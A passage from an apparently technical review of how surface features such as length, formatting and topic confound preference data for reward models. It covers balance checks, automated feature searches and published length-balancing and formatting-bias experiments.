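The correction recovered most of the possible gain even in the hard setting. This was easier because popularity simply added to the outcome in the simulation, and because the correction could use an instrumental variable, meaning something that affects the outcome only by shifting the confounder. For length, the maker of a synthetic dataset could create an instrument by telling the generators at random to write briefly or at length, then estimate the effect of length on the judge's labels and subtract it. This use is an extrapolation, and the method would fail if the instruction also changed the quality of the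 answers.

Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, deal with the context in which people judged the responses. In HH-RLHF, the context is whether the task was about helpfulness or harmlessness. In SHP, a dataset of Reddit answers ranked by votes, it is one of 18 communities. Their method uses backdoor adjustment, which averages the predicted preference over all contexts in fixed proportions, so that it no longer depends on which contexts happen to go with which prompts. (A similarly named method, *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation* (2026), applies the same idea to recommending products and media.)

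The algorithm inserts several randomly drawn contexts into each prompt and averages the DPO loss over them, but it keeps the original label for all of them. A pair that one community ranked then appears as if other communities had ranked it the same way, so the model learns to ignore the context rather than learning how each community would have voted.

The gains are modest. On SHP, the method ranked held-out pairs correctly 3 to 6 percentage points more often than DPO, and on HH-RLHF 1 to 3 points more often. All the reported accuracies are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 pairs and a standard error of about 3 points. When a model judged the generated answers, the largest model did slightly worse on HH-RLHF with the method than with plain DPO.

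Le and colleagues follow the usual advice to adjust only for variables that precede the treatment. In their causal diagram, the treatment is the response itself, including its length and formatting, so they do not adjust for either.

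## Checking whether a dataset is balanced

Matching can fail without visible signs, for instance when the bins are too wide or the propensity model leaves out an interaction. Stuart therefore advises researchers to measure balance after every attempt and to try another method if the balance is poor. The standard measures come from studies that compare two groups of people, so they need some changes to suit preference pairs.

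### Measures for two groups

The most common measure is the standardized mean difference. For a feature such as length, it is

d = (m_c − m_r) / s,

where m_c and m_r are the feature's averages among the chosen and rejected responses, and s is a standard deviation. Wan uses s = √((s_c² + s_r²)/2), which averages the variances of the two groups, while Stuart uses the standard deviation of the full treated group. If chosen responses average 270 tokens, rejected responses average 220 and s is 200, then d is 0.25.

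Wan gives ±0.1 as the usual limit. *Randomization-Based Inference for Average Treatment Effects in Inexactly Matched Observational Studies* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) mentions 0.2, and Stuart reports Rubin's limit of 0.25. Rubin's limit is only for judging whether a regression after matching can be trusted to remove the remaining imbalance. Ordinary reward model training has no such step, so 0.1 seems the better starting point, though nobody has derived any of these limits for preference data.

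Rubin also wanted the ratio of the two groups' variances to lie between 0.5 and 2. He applied this to the propensity score and to the part of each covariate that the score does not explain, but the ratio is also useful for a single feature. Suppose half the chosen responses have 100 tokens and half have 300, while half the rejected responses have 180 and half have 220. Both groups average 200 tokens, so d is zero, yet a rule that picks the response further from 200 tokens is right every time. The imbalance appears in the variance ratio, which is 10,000/400 = 25, and in the average squared length, which is 50,000 for the chosen responses and 40,400 for the rejected ones. This is why Stuart recommends computing d for squares and two-way interactions as well as for the features themselves.

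The same s should be used before and after matching. Suppose matching halves the average length gap from 40 tokens to 20 and, by removing the longest responses, also halves the standard deviation from 200 to 100. If s is recomputed after matching, d stays at 0.2, which hides the improvement. With the original s, d falls to 0.1. Recomputing s can also cause a worse error, because if matching increases the spread, d can fall even though the gap has not changed.

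Hypothesis tests are a poor substitute for d because a p-value depends on the number of pairs as well as on the imbalance. Suppose chosen responses are 5 tokens longer on average and the length differences have a standard deviation of 200. With 30,000 pairs, a t-test gives a p-value below 0.0001. If we keep a random tenth of the pairs and the average difference stays at 5 tokens, the p-value rises to about 0.17. The dataset now passes the test, although it is no more balanced than before. Stuart cites a similar example in which randomly discarding untreated people seemed to improve balance. Since most matching methods discard data, p-values tend to overstate how much they improve balance.

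### Measures for pairs

The standardized mean difference can badly understate a confound when the data come in pairs. Much of the variation in length comes from the prompts, since some ask for an essay and others for a date. That variation makes s larger, but it cancels when a reward model compares two answers to the same prompt. In the earlier caliper example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer in every pair. If lengths have a standard deviation of 300 tokens, d is only 0.07, which passes even the strictest limit, although a rule that picks the longer response is right for every pair.

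The obvious correction is to divide the mean of the feature difference Δ (the chosen response's value minus the rejected one's) by the standard deviation of Δ. If the differences follow a bell curve, this ratio for length determines the accuracy of always picking the longer response. A ratio of 0.1 gives 54% and 0.25 gives 60%. The jargon imbalance in the Skywork data was 54.4%, and reward models trained on that data clearly favoured jargon, though perhaps for other reasons. A ratio of 0.1 may therefore be too loose a limit.

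In practice, differences often don't follow a bell curve, so it is worth computing the mean and the accuracy separately. If the chosen response is 10 tokens longer in 90% of pairs and 90 tokens shorter in the rest, the mean difference is zero, but picking the longer response is right 90% of the time. If the chosen response is 200 tokens longer in half the pairs and 20 tokens shorter in the other half, picking the longer response is right only half the time, but the mean difference is +90 tokens. In the linear model, the mean determines the first update to the length weight.

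A symmetry check covers both cases. It tests whether positive and negative differences of each size are equally common, which is the goal of coarsened matching across pairs. The check can count both signs in each 10-token bin, or it can use a quantile plot, which Stuart recommends for comparing two groups. The plot sets the quantiles of Δ against those of −Δ, and points off the diagonal indicate asymmetry. Symmetry is not sufficient, however. In the example with lengths of 100, 180, 220 and 300 tokens, random pairing gives differences of ±80 and ±120 in equal numbers, so the dataset passes even though there is a pattern in the squares and the variances.

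### The surface-only classifier as a test

Checking features one at a time will miss combinations, so the most useful single test is probably a surface-only classifier, like the one Curci and colleagues trained on formatting features. It works like the propensity model for pairs, except that it receives the prompt's domain and the features of both responses, not only their differences. We split the pairs so that no prompt appears in both the training and test sets, then compare the classifier's test accuracy with 50%.

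The classifier should be new and more flexible than any model used for the matching. The propensity model is a poor check on balance, because matching balances the differences that model could detect. It would still miss the opposite list preferences in maths and conversation, whereas a set of decision trees with the domain as an input would detect them.

The test set has to be large enough to detect a small departure from chance. With 2,000 test pairs, accuracy has a standard error of 1.1 percentage points, so an accuracy of 52% could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.5 percentage points.

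The classification permutation test from statistics, which Zhu and colleagues cite as a balance test for matched data, is similar to this check. It compares the classifier's accuracy on the real labels with its accuracy when the labels are shuffled. For preference pairs, shuffling means randomly swapping "chosen" and "rejected" within each pair.

Wan criticizes a related measure, the C statistic (also called AUROC), because it rises by chance as pruning shrinks the sample. That objection applies when researchers compute the statistic on the same data they used to fit the classifier. On separate test pairs, a classifier that has learned only chance patterns will score below 50% about as often as above it.

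### A dataset that passes overall

The following invented dataset has equal numbers of coding and travel questions before and after matching. Matching balanced length, list use and one topic (whether the response discusses cost), but only across the two question types combined. Each d uses the standard deviation of the full dataset before matching.

| Feature | Before: chosen / rejected | d | After: chosen / rejected | d |
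|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 270 / 220 | 0.25 | 230 / 226 | 0.02 |
| Has a list | 60% / 40% | 0.41 | 50% / 49% | 0.02 |
| Discusses cost | 35% / 25% | 0.22 | 30% / 30% | 0.00 |
| Length, coding only | 300 / 220 | 0.40 | 264 / 226 | 0.19 |
| Length, travel only | 240 / 220 | 0.10 | 196 / 226 | −0.15 |
| Has a list and discusses cost | 28% / 8% | 0.54 | 24% / 8% | 0.43 |

The fourth and fifth rows show that length still predicts the label in both domains, in opposite directions. The first three rows pass comfortably and would not reveal this on their own. Most of the excess longer winners were in coding, but balancing removed longer winners from both domains. Coding therefore kept part of its original gap, while travel became less balanced than before matching, with winners going from 20 tokens longer than losers to 30 tokens shorter.

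The last row shows an interaction between lists and mentions of cost. Each is about equally common in chosen and rejected responses, but chosen responses are three times as likely to have both. A rule that picks the response with both, and guesses on ties, is right 58% of the time. Lists that don't discuss cost are more common in rejected responses (41%) than in chosen ones (26%). A reward model could learn to score lists that discuss cost higher and other lists lower, and the totals for lists would not reveal this.

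Matching again within each domain, with the combination of list and cost as a separate variable, should fix both failures. Stuart describes the same loop for propensity scores, which involves adding the terms that remain unbalanced to the model and matching again.

Checking 20 features, their 20 squares and their 190 two-way products takes 230 comparisons in each domain, or 2,300 across ten domains, and some will fail by chance. In a domain with 200 pairs, d has a standard error of about 0.1 if the two responses vary independently, so roughly a third of the features would exceed the 0.1 limit even if the labels were random. The model will still train on these chance imbalances, but they give no reason to suspect the generators or the judge. If the surface-only classifier does no better than chance on test pairs from that domain, collecting more pairs is better than pruning.

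### What a pass leaves open

The checks so far cover only measured features. Stuart points out that matching on measured variables also balances unmeasured ones to the extent that they are correlated, so balancing list use should help somewhat to balance headings. But no test can directly establish that every important feature has been measured. A partial check, which nobody seems to have tried on preference data, is to measure a few features, leave them out of the matching, and see whether they end up balanced anyway. If headings and bold text remain unbalanced after matching on length and lists, features that nobody thought to measure probably do too.

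A surface-only classifier's 50% accuracy is also weak evidence about what a large language model could find in the same text. Using a large model as the classifier would not solve this, because it would pick up the target quality as well as the confounds, as would a propensity model built on embeddings.

Inexact matches can cause too many false positives even when a balance test detects no imbalance. In *On the statistical role of inexact matching in observational studies*, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2022) simulated data with four background variables and a treatment that had no effect. One of the variables influenced both who got the treatment and the outcome. They matched each treated unit with a similar untreated one and ran a standard test for an effect. The test reported a false effect more often than the 5% of the time it should have, and the error rate appeared to rise as the sample grew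 from 200 to 2,000. They also ran a conventional balance test on every simulated dataset, and it never detected an imbalance.

The balance test failed because it only checks whether the groups differ more than they would if a coin flip had assigned each person. Matched groups are usually more alike than that, but the small differences that remain tend to lean in one direction, and an analysis of thousands of close pairs is precise enough to pick them up. Guo and Rothenhäusler note that a test which swaps labels within pairs is more likely to catch the worst cases, though it cannot show that the remaining imbalance is harmless. This is a good reason to shuffle preference labels within pairs rather than across the whole dataset.

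Later work treats this as a general problem. *Covariate-adaptive randomization inference in matched designs* (2022) states that matching is never exact on all measured covariates in datasets of any substantial size. Heng, Shen and Guo (2026), in *Propensity Score Propagation*, review several results showing that the leftover imbalance can invalidate later conclusions even in very large samples. In their simulations, confidence intervals based on matching contained the true effect much less often than they should. Their alternative to matching generates many plausible sets of propensity scores, computes an interval from each, and combines them into one wider interval. *When Does Inexact Matching Ensure Balance and Inference without Adjustment?* (2026) looks for conditions under which the standard tests remain valid.

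These results do not apply directly to reward models, which do not produce confidence intervals. But more data still makes a small remaining difference in one direction easier to learn, while a fixed limit such as 0.1 does not change with the size of the dataset. The sign of the remaining differences therefore deserves as much attention as their size, especially after caliper matching.

### Searching for features nobody listed

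Several research groups have tried to find the unlisted features automatically. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) subtract one response's text embedding from the other's in each pair and pass the result to a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to describe each input with a few features from a fixed list. They use 32 features per dataset, with about four active in each pair. A language model then reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes how the responses differ. Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the description only if the model's judgments match the feature's values better than chance. Finally, a logistic regression estimates how much each feature affects the label when the length difference is held constant.

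The first steps need no labels, so someone building a dataset could run them to see how the responses differ before paying a judge.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, most of them with human labels. In data from LMArena, a site where people vote between chatbot answers, Markdown formatting raised a response's predicted chance of winning by 19 percentage points, and refusing the request lowered it by 31 points. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, emphasizing sustainability lowered the chance by 34 points. Few people would have put sustainability on a list of surface features to match. The penalty does not seem to reflect the annotators' politics, since 75% described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, but a reward model could still learn to penalize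 it where it is relevant.

They also showed that one of these features affects trained models. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%). Its other abilities did not measurably change. Refusing was part of safe behavior here, so the search had found bad labels rather than a confound that should be balanced.

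The method also leaves much unexplained. On average, only about 20 of the 32 features got a reliable description. A classifier using all 32 reached an AUROC of 0.672, against 0.766 for a reward model fine-tuned on the same data. Some of that gap must come from real differences in quality, but some could come from cues that the autoencoder missed. The regression also gives each feature a single weight for the whole dataset, so it would miss effects that cancel between domains unless it is repeated in each domain.

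An older approach, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), prompts a language model to propose principles that explain the labels. Movva and colleagues compared it with the autoencoder on five datasets and found that 28 of the 50 top features from Inverse Constitutional AI significantly predicted the label, versus 43 of 50 from the autoencoder.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses a language model to propose surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points", as short programs that return true or false. Ravuru and Srivastava keep a pattern only if it predicts the label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. They ran this search separately on each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2 and measured each pattern by its odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the odds of the label are twice as high when the pattern is present.

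| Subset | Pattern | Predicts | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.1 |
| Safety | Apologetic wording | Chosen | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 |
| Factuality | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.0 |

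Heavy formatting predicts the rejected response in Focus and the chosen one in Factuality, a reversal that a check on totals can hide. The result for Ties is also concerning, because Ravuru and Srivastava describe that subset as deliberately length-neutral. In the sixth subset, which tests precise instruction-following, none of 95 candidate patterns survived. Ravuru and Srivastava rightly decline to call it clean, since their code cannot express topic or style.

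A pattern in the data also doesn't prove that a model uses it. In a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, Ravuru and Srivastava edited patterns out of the text and checked whether two trained classifiers changed their predictions. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 had no reliable effect on either classifier, and three others affected only one of them. They did not run this test on RewardBench 2. Failing to find a pattern in the data doesn't prove that a model ignores it either, and there is a proof that scores computed on a dataset are not enough to confirm that a fix has worked.

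Another way to look for confounds is to start with the reward model. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identifies six habits that may raise an answer's score without improving the answer, including redundant elaboration, prestigious language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. Fine-tuning three reward models on data built around these habits improved their results on two tests of bias.

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* applied autoencoders to the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on HH-RLHF. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer raised its score. Telling the user "you're right" also raised scores, while web addresses and "I don't know" lowered them. The search covered only the 2,000 pairs with the largest score gaps, and removing the features it found rarely accounted for the whole effect.

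A reader of that post then counted the phrases in the training data. "https://" appeared only in the chosen response in 199 pairs and only in the rejected response in 940, so when just one response had a web address, it was the rejected one 83% of the time. Some of this imbalance may reflect a real difference in quality, because older models often invented addresses. If it is a confound, subsampling could balance it by keeping all 199 pairs and dropping 741 of the 940.

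## Experiments that balanced length

Length is easy to measure, and researchers have balanced it more often than any other surface feature. They usually use length balancing, the coarsened matching across pairs described earlier. The two most detailed tests used reward models of 7 to 13 billion parameters, built on language models from 2023 and 2024.

### One procedure on three datasets

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models from Llama-7B on three datasets: WebGPT, which contains long answers to general questions; Stack, which contains answers from technical question-and-answer sites; and the helpfulness part of RLCD, the synthetic dataset built from contrasting prompts.

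| Dataset | Source of labels | Pairs | Average tokens per response | Longer response is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Human raters | 19,600 | 169 | 55.7% |
| Stack | Upvotes | 100,000 | 236 | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Contrasting prompts | 40,000 | 45 | 63.1% |

These imbalances are mild, but the reward models relied on length far more than one would expect from the last column. For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers and correlated their lengths with their rewards. The average correlation was highest, at 0.72, on WebGPT, which has the smallest imbalance of the three.

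They then used each reward model to train a language model with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a reinforcement learning method that adjusts a model to earn more reward. On WebGPT, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

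Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a simple formula that rewarded only length, up to a target. Simulated raters (a panel of prompted language models) preferred the resulting WebGPT model to the starting model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO with the learned reward model. On RLCD, the length formula did slightly better, 64% to 63%.

They then balanced each dataset in 10-token bins, dropping the surplus pairs from the larger side of each bin. Given the imbalances above, this must have removed at least 11% of the pairs from WebGPT, 19% from Stack and 26% from RLCD.

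| Dataset | Accuracy, original data | Accuracy, balanced data | Correlation with length, original | Correlation with length, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 61.5% | 52.6% | 0.72 | −0.13 |
| Stack | 70.0% | 61.9% | 0.55 | −0.09 |
| RLCD | 80.0% | 73.1% | 0.67 | 0.62 |

The reward model's 52.6% accuracy on WebGPT is barely distinguishable from guessing, since the test set of about 1,600 pairs gives a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. Its lack of correlation with length is therefore less encouraging than it looks, because a model that had learned nothing would also show no correlation.

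The Stack results are better evidence that balancing can work. The reward model trained on balanced data still ranked 61.9% of 10,000 test pairs correctly, more than always choosing the longer response would, and its rewards had almost no correlation with length. On RLCD, the only synthetic dataset of the three, accuracy fell by seven points and the length bias hardly changed.

The language models trained against these reward models followed the same pattern. On Stack, answers averaged 148 tokens with the balanced reward model, compared with 257 with the original and 203 before PPO. Simulated raters preferred the shorter answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, answers averaged 82 tokens instead of 94, still longer than the 59 before PPO, and the raters preferred them only 44% of the time. Singhal and colleagues do not report these results for WebGPT.

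Some of the balanced model's advantage may come from having room to finish its answers. Answers in this experiment could be at most 256 tokens long, so the ordinary Stack model's average of 257 means that nearly every one of its answers hit the limit. Several of the sample answers in the paper stop mid-sentence. The balanced model usually finished within the limit. Its win with shorter answers is still impressive if the raters tend to favour long ones, as Singhal and colleagues suspect they might.

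### A replication on WebGPT

In *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025) repeated the procedure on WebGPT with the same 10-token bins and a different language model, Vicuna-7B. They used it as a baseline for their own method, which lets the reward model adjust its length preference to the prompt. The table also includes their results for two other base models, and for the balanced WebGPT reward model on two datasets it had not trained on, including RM-static, a set of conversations from HH-RLHF.

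| Reward model and test data | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, balanced | Correlation, original | Correlation, balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B, WebGPT | 62.2% | 59.1% | 0.51 | −0.11 |
| Llama-3-8B, WebGPT | 64.5% | 61.0% | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Vicuna-13B, WebGPT | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Vicuna-7B, Stack | 60.7% | 54.2% | 0.36 | −0.05 |
| Vicuna-7B, RM-static | 63.4% | 63.3% | 0.66 | 0.32 |

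The first row shows that a reward model trained on balanced WebGPT data can do clearly better than chance without favouring long answers. In every row, balancing weakened the correlation but also lowered accuracy, by up to 6.5 points.

Some loss of accuracy is to be expected even if the reward model is no worse at judging quality. Longer answers win more often in the test pairs too, so a model that favours length gets some of them right for the wrong reason. Bu and colleagues provide the numbers to check this, because they split the WebGPT test pairs by which response won:

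| Training data | Wrong when the shorter response won | Wrong when the longer response won | Accuracy if both kinds count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.2% | 19.5% | 58.2% |
| Balanced | 37.2% | 44.3% | 59.2% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. When the two kinds of pair count equally, the balanced reward model is one point more accurate than the original. That difference is too small to mean much, particularly as the published figures are not quite consistent. The original model's accuracy and error rates imply that the longer response won in 59% of the test pairs, while the balanced model's imply 53%.

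Bu and colleagues interpret the same numbers less favourably. They call the pairs won by the shorter response "length-neutral" and the rest "length-sensitive", and conclude that balancing overcorrects, because errors on length-sensitive pairs rose from 19% to 44%. The split depends only on which response won, although the names suggest that it depends on whether the question calls for a detailed answer.

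Part of the trade-off follows from that definition. A rule that always picks the longer response gets every length-sensitive pair right and every length-neutral pair wrong, while a coin flip gets half of each wrong. Any method that weakens a length preference will therefore tend to raise one error rate and lower the other. Researchers would have to classify the questions before looking at the labels to find out whether balancing hurts performance on questions that need long answers.

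Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, make this argument about their own method, which changes the training loss but not the data. With Qwen2.5-7B, the method lowered the reward model's accuracy from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where the chosen response was longer, and raised it from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where the chosen response was shorter. Overall accuracy fell by 0.4 points because pairs with a longer chosen response made up 58% of the test set. A language model trained on labels from the corrected reward model still did better in comparisons that adjust for length, with a win rate of 62.2%, against 58.6% without the correction.

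Even so, Bu and colleagues' results show signs of real overcorrection. The balanced reward model makes more errors when the longer response won than when the shorter one did, so it leans slightly towards short answers. Unequal quality gaps can produce such a penalty on length, as in the earlier linear example, but nobody measured those gaps here.

The effect was much larger after reinforcement learning. The starting model's answers averaged 198 tokens. Training with the original reward model lengthened them to 261, while training with the balanced one cut them by 37% from the starting length, to 125. The corresponding drop in Singhal and colleagues' Stack experiment was 27%. The correlations behind these two drops were only −0.11 and −0.09, which most people would consider close to neutral.

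A small correlation on test responses is therefore weak evidence that a reward model is safe to optimize against. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) prove more generally that scores on a fixed set of test responses can be identical whether a correction has removed a bias, overshot, or moved the optimization pressure to another feature. Distinguishing these outcomes requires examining the responses a model writes after optimizing against the corrected reward. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed came with enough evidence from such responses.

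GPT-4o compared the answers from Bu and colleagues' trained models. It preferred the balanced model's answer 25% of the time and the original model's 45% of the time, with 30% ties. The balanced model won 30% of comparisons and lost 34% on length-neutral questions, but won 20% and lost 56% on length-sensitive ones. The starting model did worse against the original model, winning 16% of comparisons and losing 50%, and its answers were longer than the balanced model's.

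These comparisons probably understate the balanced model's quality. The original model's answers were twice as long, GPT-4o appears to favour longer answers, and the win rates don't adjust for length. But 125 tokens may be too few for the open-ended questions in WebGPT. Human ratings of the same answers, or a judge with a length adjustment, could help separate these possibilities.

### Why the bias survived on RLCD

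Balancing failed on RLCD, the dataset most relevant to synthetic data. Singhal and colleagues attribute this to a few "easy" examples that dominate training. They trained reward models on each dataset for five passes and recorded the difference in score between the chosen and rejected responses, averaged over all passes but the first. For most pairs the difference stayed close to zero, so the model had learned little from them.

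When the model was confident, it usually favored the longer response, whether or not that was the chosen one. Singhal and colleagues conclude that reward models struggle to learn deeper features from most pairs and fall back on length, and that they remain vulnerable to this even after balancing.

This account convincingly explains how reward models develop a length bias, but not why RLCD is different. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, where balancing eliminated the correlation with length. RLCD's pairs were easier to learn from, and the paper's plots suggest that the reward model used signals other than length there.

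In one partial test of this explanation, Singhal and colleagues retrained the reward models on about half of each dataset, keeping the pairs on which the first model had low confidence. If a few easy pairs were the main cause, this should have removed most of the bias. But the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD and from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. It fell more on Stack, from 0.55 to 0.31. They do not report a run that combined this filter with length balancing.

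A more likely explanation, in my view of the evidence, would be that longer RLCD replies contain more of what the labels reward.

The correlation comes from fresh answers and reflects every reason longer answers might score higher. A reward model that rewards specific suggestions, regardless of length, would still score longer replies higher if they contain more suggestions. Balancing length would not change that. *One Bias After Another* (2026) cites earlier work that similarly explains length bias by how desirable a response is and how much information it contains, rather than treating it as only a spurious correlation.

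A result from Zhao and colleagues is consistent with this explanation. They fitted a curve of reward against length for ordinary reward models trained on HH-RLHF, the source of RLCD's prompts. Reward rose steeply up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or declined slightly. RLCD responses average 45 tokens, so most would fall on the steep part, where another sentence often adds something useful. However, the curve can't separate useful content from bias, because both influenced the reward models it comes from.

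The other result is the RM-static row in the table from Bu and colleagues. Their balanced reward model had a slightly negative correlation with length on WebGPT but a correlation of 0.32 on conversations from HH-RLHF. That model never trained on RLCD, so some of the correlation seems to come from this kind of conversation. But the correlation can't all be legitimate, because it fell to 0.43 on RLCD with no loss of accuracy when Singhal and colleagues added pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response to a different prompt.

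The linear model also suggests that opposed pairs correct an existing length preference only while the reward model is unsure which response is better. RLCD's labels were the easiest of the three to predict, even after balancing, so its opposed pairs would have corrected the preference least. Nobody has tested this possibility, which would matter only if the reward model favoured length at the start of training or began to soon after.

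Length differences remaining within the bins are a less likely explanation. They average at most 4.5 tokens, which is 10% of a typical RLCD response and 2% of a typical Stack response. But longer and shorter responses win equally often within each bin, so these differences alone seem unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.62.

A direct test would be to pad an answer without changing its content and check which version the balanced RLCD reward model scores higher. If it scored both versions the same, the remaining correlation would mostly reflect content. *One Bias After Another* uses similar material to measure length bias, namely maths answers that a language model has made more verbose without making them wrong.

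### The 100-token limit in Olmo 3

The most prominent recent use of length matching is in the full-scale training pipeline of Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). The preference data for the Instruct models, which answer without a long reasoning process, has about 260,000 prompts. Some pairs follow the size rule, with Qwen3-32B writing the chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one. In others, GPT-4.1 picked the best and worst of four responses.

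Both methods favoured long responses. Before filtering, the chosen response was longer by more than 538 tokens in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs and by more than 564 tokens in a fifth of the pairs built by size. For the chat and multi-turn subsets, Ettinger and colleagues therefore kept only pairs whose responses differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This is within-pair caliper matching, although they call it length control.

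The filter covers only part of the data. The multi-turn subset has 10,000 prompts and WildChat, the largest source of ordinary chat, has about 30,000, which together make up roughly a sixth of the total. The other domains, including maths and code, kept their length differences, presumably because longer answers help with reasoning. The version of DPO used for training also divides each response's score by its length, which is another protection against length bias.

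To choose the limit, Ettinger and colleagues built datasets with several different cutoffs and took the best model for each. They then weighed benchmark performance against answer length and tried the models out by hand. They report three effects of length control:

- Answers became substantially shorter.
- Scores fell on benchmarks where long answers help, particularly the maths tests AIME and MATH. The team still preferred the shorter model almost every time in its informal tests.
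- After the next stage, reinforcement learning, the length-controlled model performed better than the one without length control. Its training was also steadier on most benchmarks.

Maths scores dropped even though the filter applied to chat and multi-turn pairs. If the maths pairs were the same in both versions, a preference for brevity learned from conversation must have carried over to maths.

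Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that the later improvement came from the fixed limit on answer length during reinforcement learning, about 8,000 tokens for the 7B model. A model that uses fewer tokens for each step can fit more reasoning within that limit. This benefit would come from brevity and not necessarily from a less biased preference signal, so a model made concise in some other way might improve just as much.

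The team describes these effects only in words, so it is hard to judge their size. The filter may also not be the only difference between the models compared, because the team varied the learning rate and the amount of data and picked the best model for each cutoff. A caliper doesn't control which response is longer, so the chosen response could still be longer in most of the filtered pairs. It would be useful to know how often it was, and whether balancing the direction as well would have changed the result.

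### Two more recent attempts

Some later methods balance length as one step among several. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, train small reward models to decide which preference pairs a larger model should learn from. To keep those reward models from favouring length, they sort the pairs into two groups by whether the chosen response is shorter or not, and sample the groups more evenly. If f₊ and f₋ are the groups' shares of the data, the new share of the first group is

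exp(f₊/τ) / (exp(f₊/τ) + exp(f₋/τ)),

where the temperature τ controls how even the sample is. With RLCD's 63.1% and a temperature of 1, the share would fall to about 56.5%. A very high temperature gives an almost even split, while a temperature well below 0.5 makes the imbalance worse. Even an even split balances only the direction of the differences, not their size.

Zhang and colleagues also subtracted a length penalty from the reward. Removing both the penalty and balanced sampling made the selected data less useful for training. Setting only the penalty to zero also hurt, which suggests that balanced sampling was not enough by itself. They did not compare balanced sampling alone with no correction, so its contribution remains unclear.

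Length can also need balancing when it is part of the target quality. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), models learn to describe images with a requested vocabulary, grammar and length. In the original preference pairs, 164 rejected descriptions were too short and only 60 were too long. Picking the longer description would be right in 73% of those pairs, so a model could learn to write more instead of writing the requested amount.

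The researchers built another set with equal numbers of errors in each direction, for both length and vocabulary. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on it met all the requirements at once more often than one trained on the original pairs, by 6.5 percentage points on one set of images and 8.0 on another. An 8B model also improved on both image sets. A 4B model gained less, with an improvement of only 0.1 points on the second image set (confidence interval −2.6 to 2.9). The researchers caution that the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing length, because the vocabulary pairs also changed and each version had a single training run.

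## Formatting, topic and the biases that remain

Tokens are easy to count, but other features that separate chosen from rejected responses are rarer, like bold text, or harder to measure, like a confident tone. Few researchers have tried to balance these features, so most of the evidence is about how they affect reward model scores.

### Formatting

In the early study *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how few biased pairs it takes to bias a reward model. They took pairs from UltraFeedback, removed any that contained the format under study, and added a few in which the chosen response had the format and the rejected response was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models preferred the formatted version in 200 new pairs of the same kind, with ties counting half.

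| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold text | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset had at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.70% is at most about 500. As in the earlier heading experiment, the pairs isolate a single style feature, so the effect is probably larger than it would be in ordinary data. Closely matching pairs therefore carries a risk, because the more alike two responses are, the more the model can learn from any feature that the matching missed.

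Ordinary data can also produce a strong bias. A reward model trained on the unfiltered pairs preferred the bold version 89.0% of the time and the list version 92.5%, although fewer than 2% of responses contain bold text. Judges are one likely source of this bias. When GPT-4 Turbo compared two responses that differed in only one feature, it chose the version with bold text, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links or an affirmative tone 76% to 90% of the time.

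Zhang and colleagues also tried deleting every pair in which either response had bold text or a list. The preferences fell to 49.0% and 52.5%, but this removed 57% of the pairs, and accuracy on four parts of the original RewardBench fell by 4 to 8 points. They conclude that filtering is not enough, but deletion is cruder than exact matching, which would have kept pairs in which both responses had the same formatting. They also did not train on a random 43% of the data for comparison, so the drop in accuracy could come from the smaller dataset or from the loss of well-organized answers. Changing the training loss to penalize a correlation between score and formatting removed about as much bias without a clear loss of accuracy.

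Language models trained against these reward models used more bold text and lists than before, even when the reward model's data contained neither. The effect was stronger in online training, where the reward model keeps scoring new answers as the language model changes.

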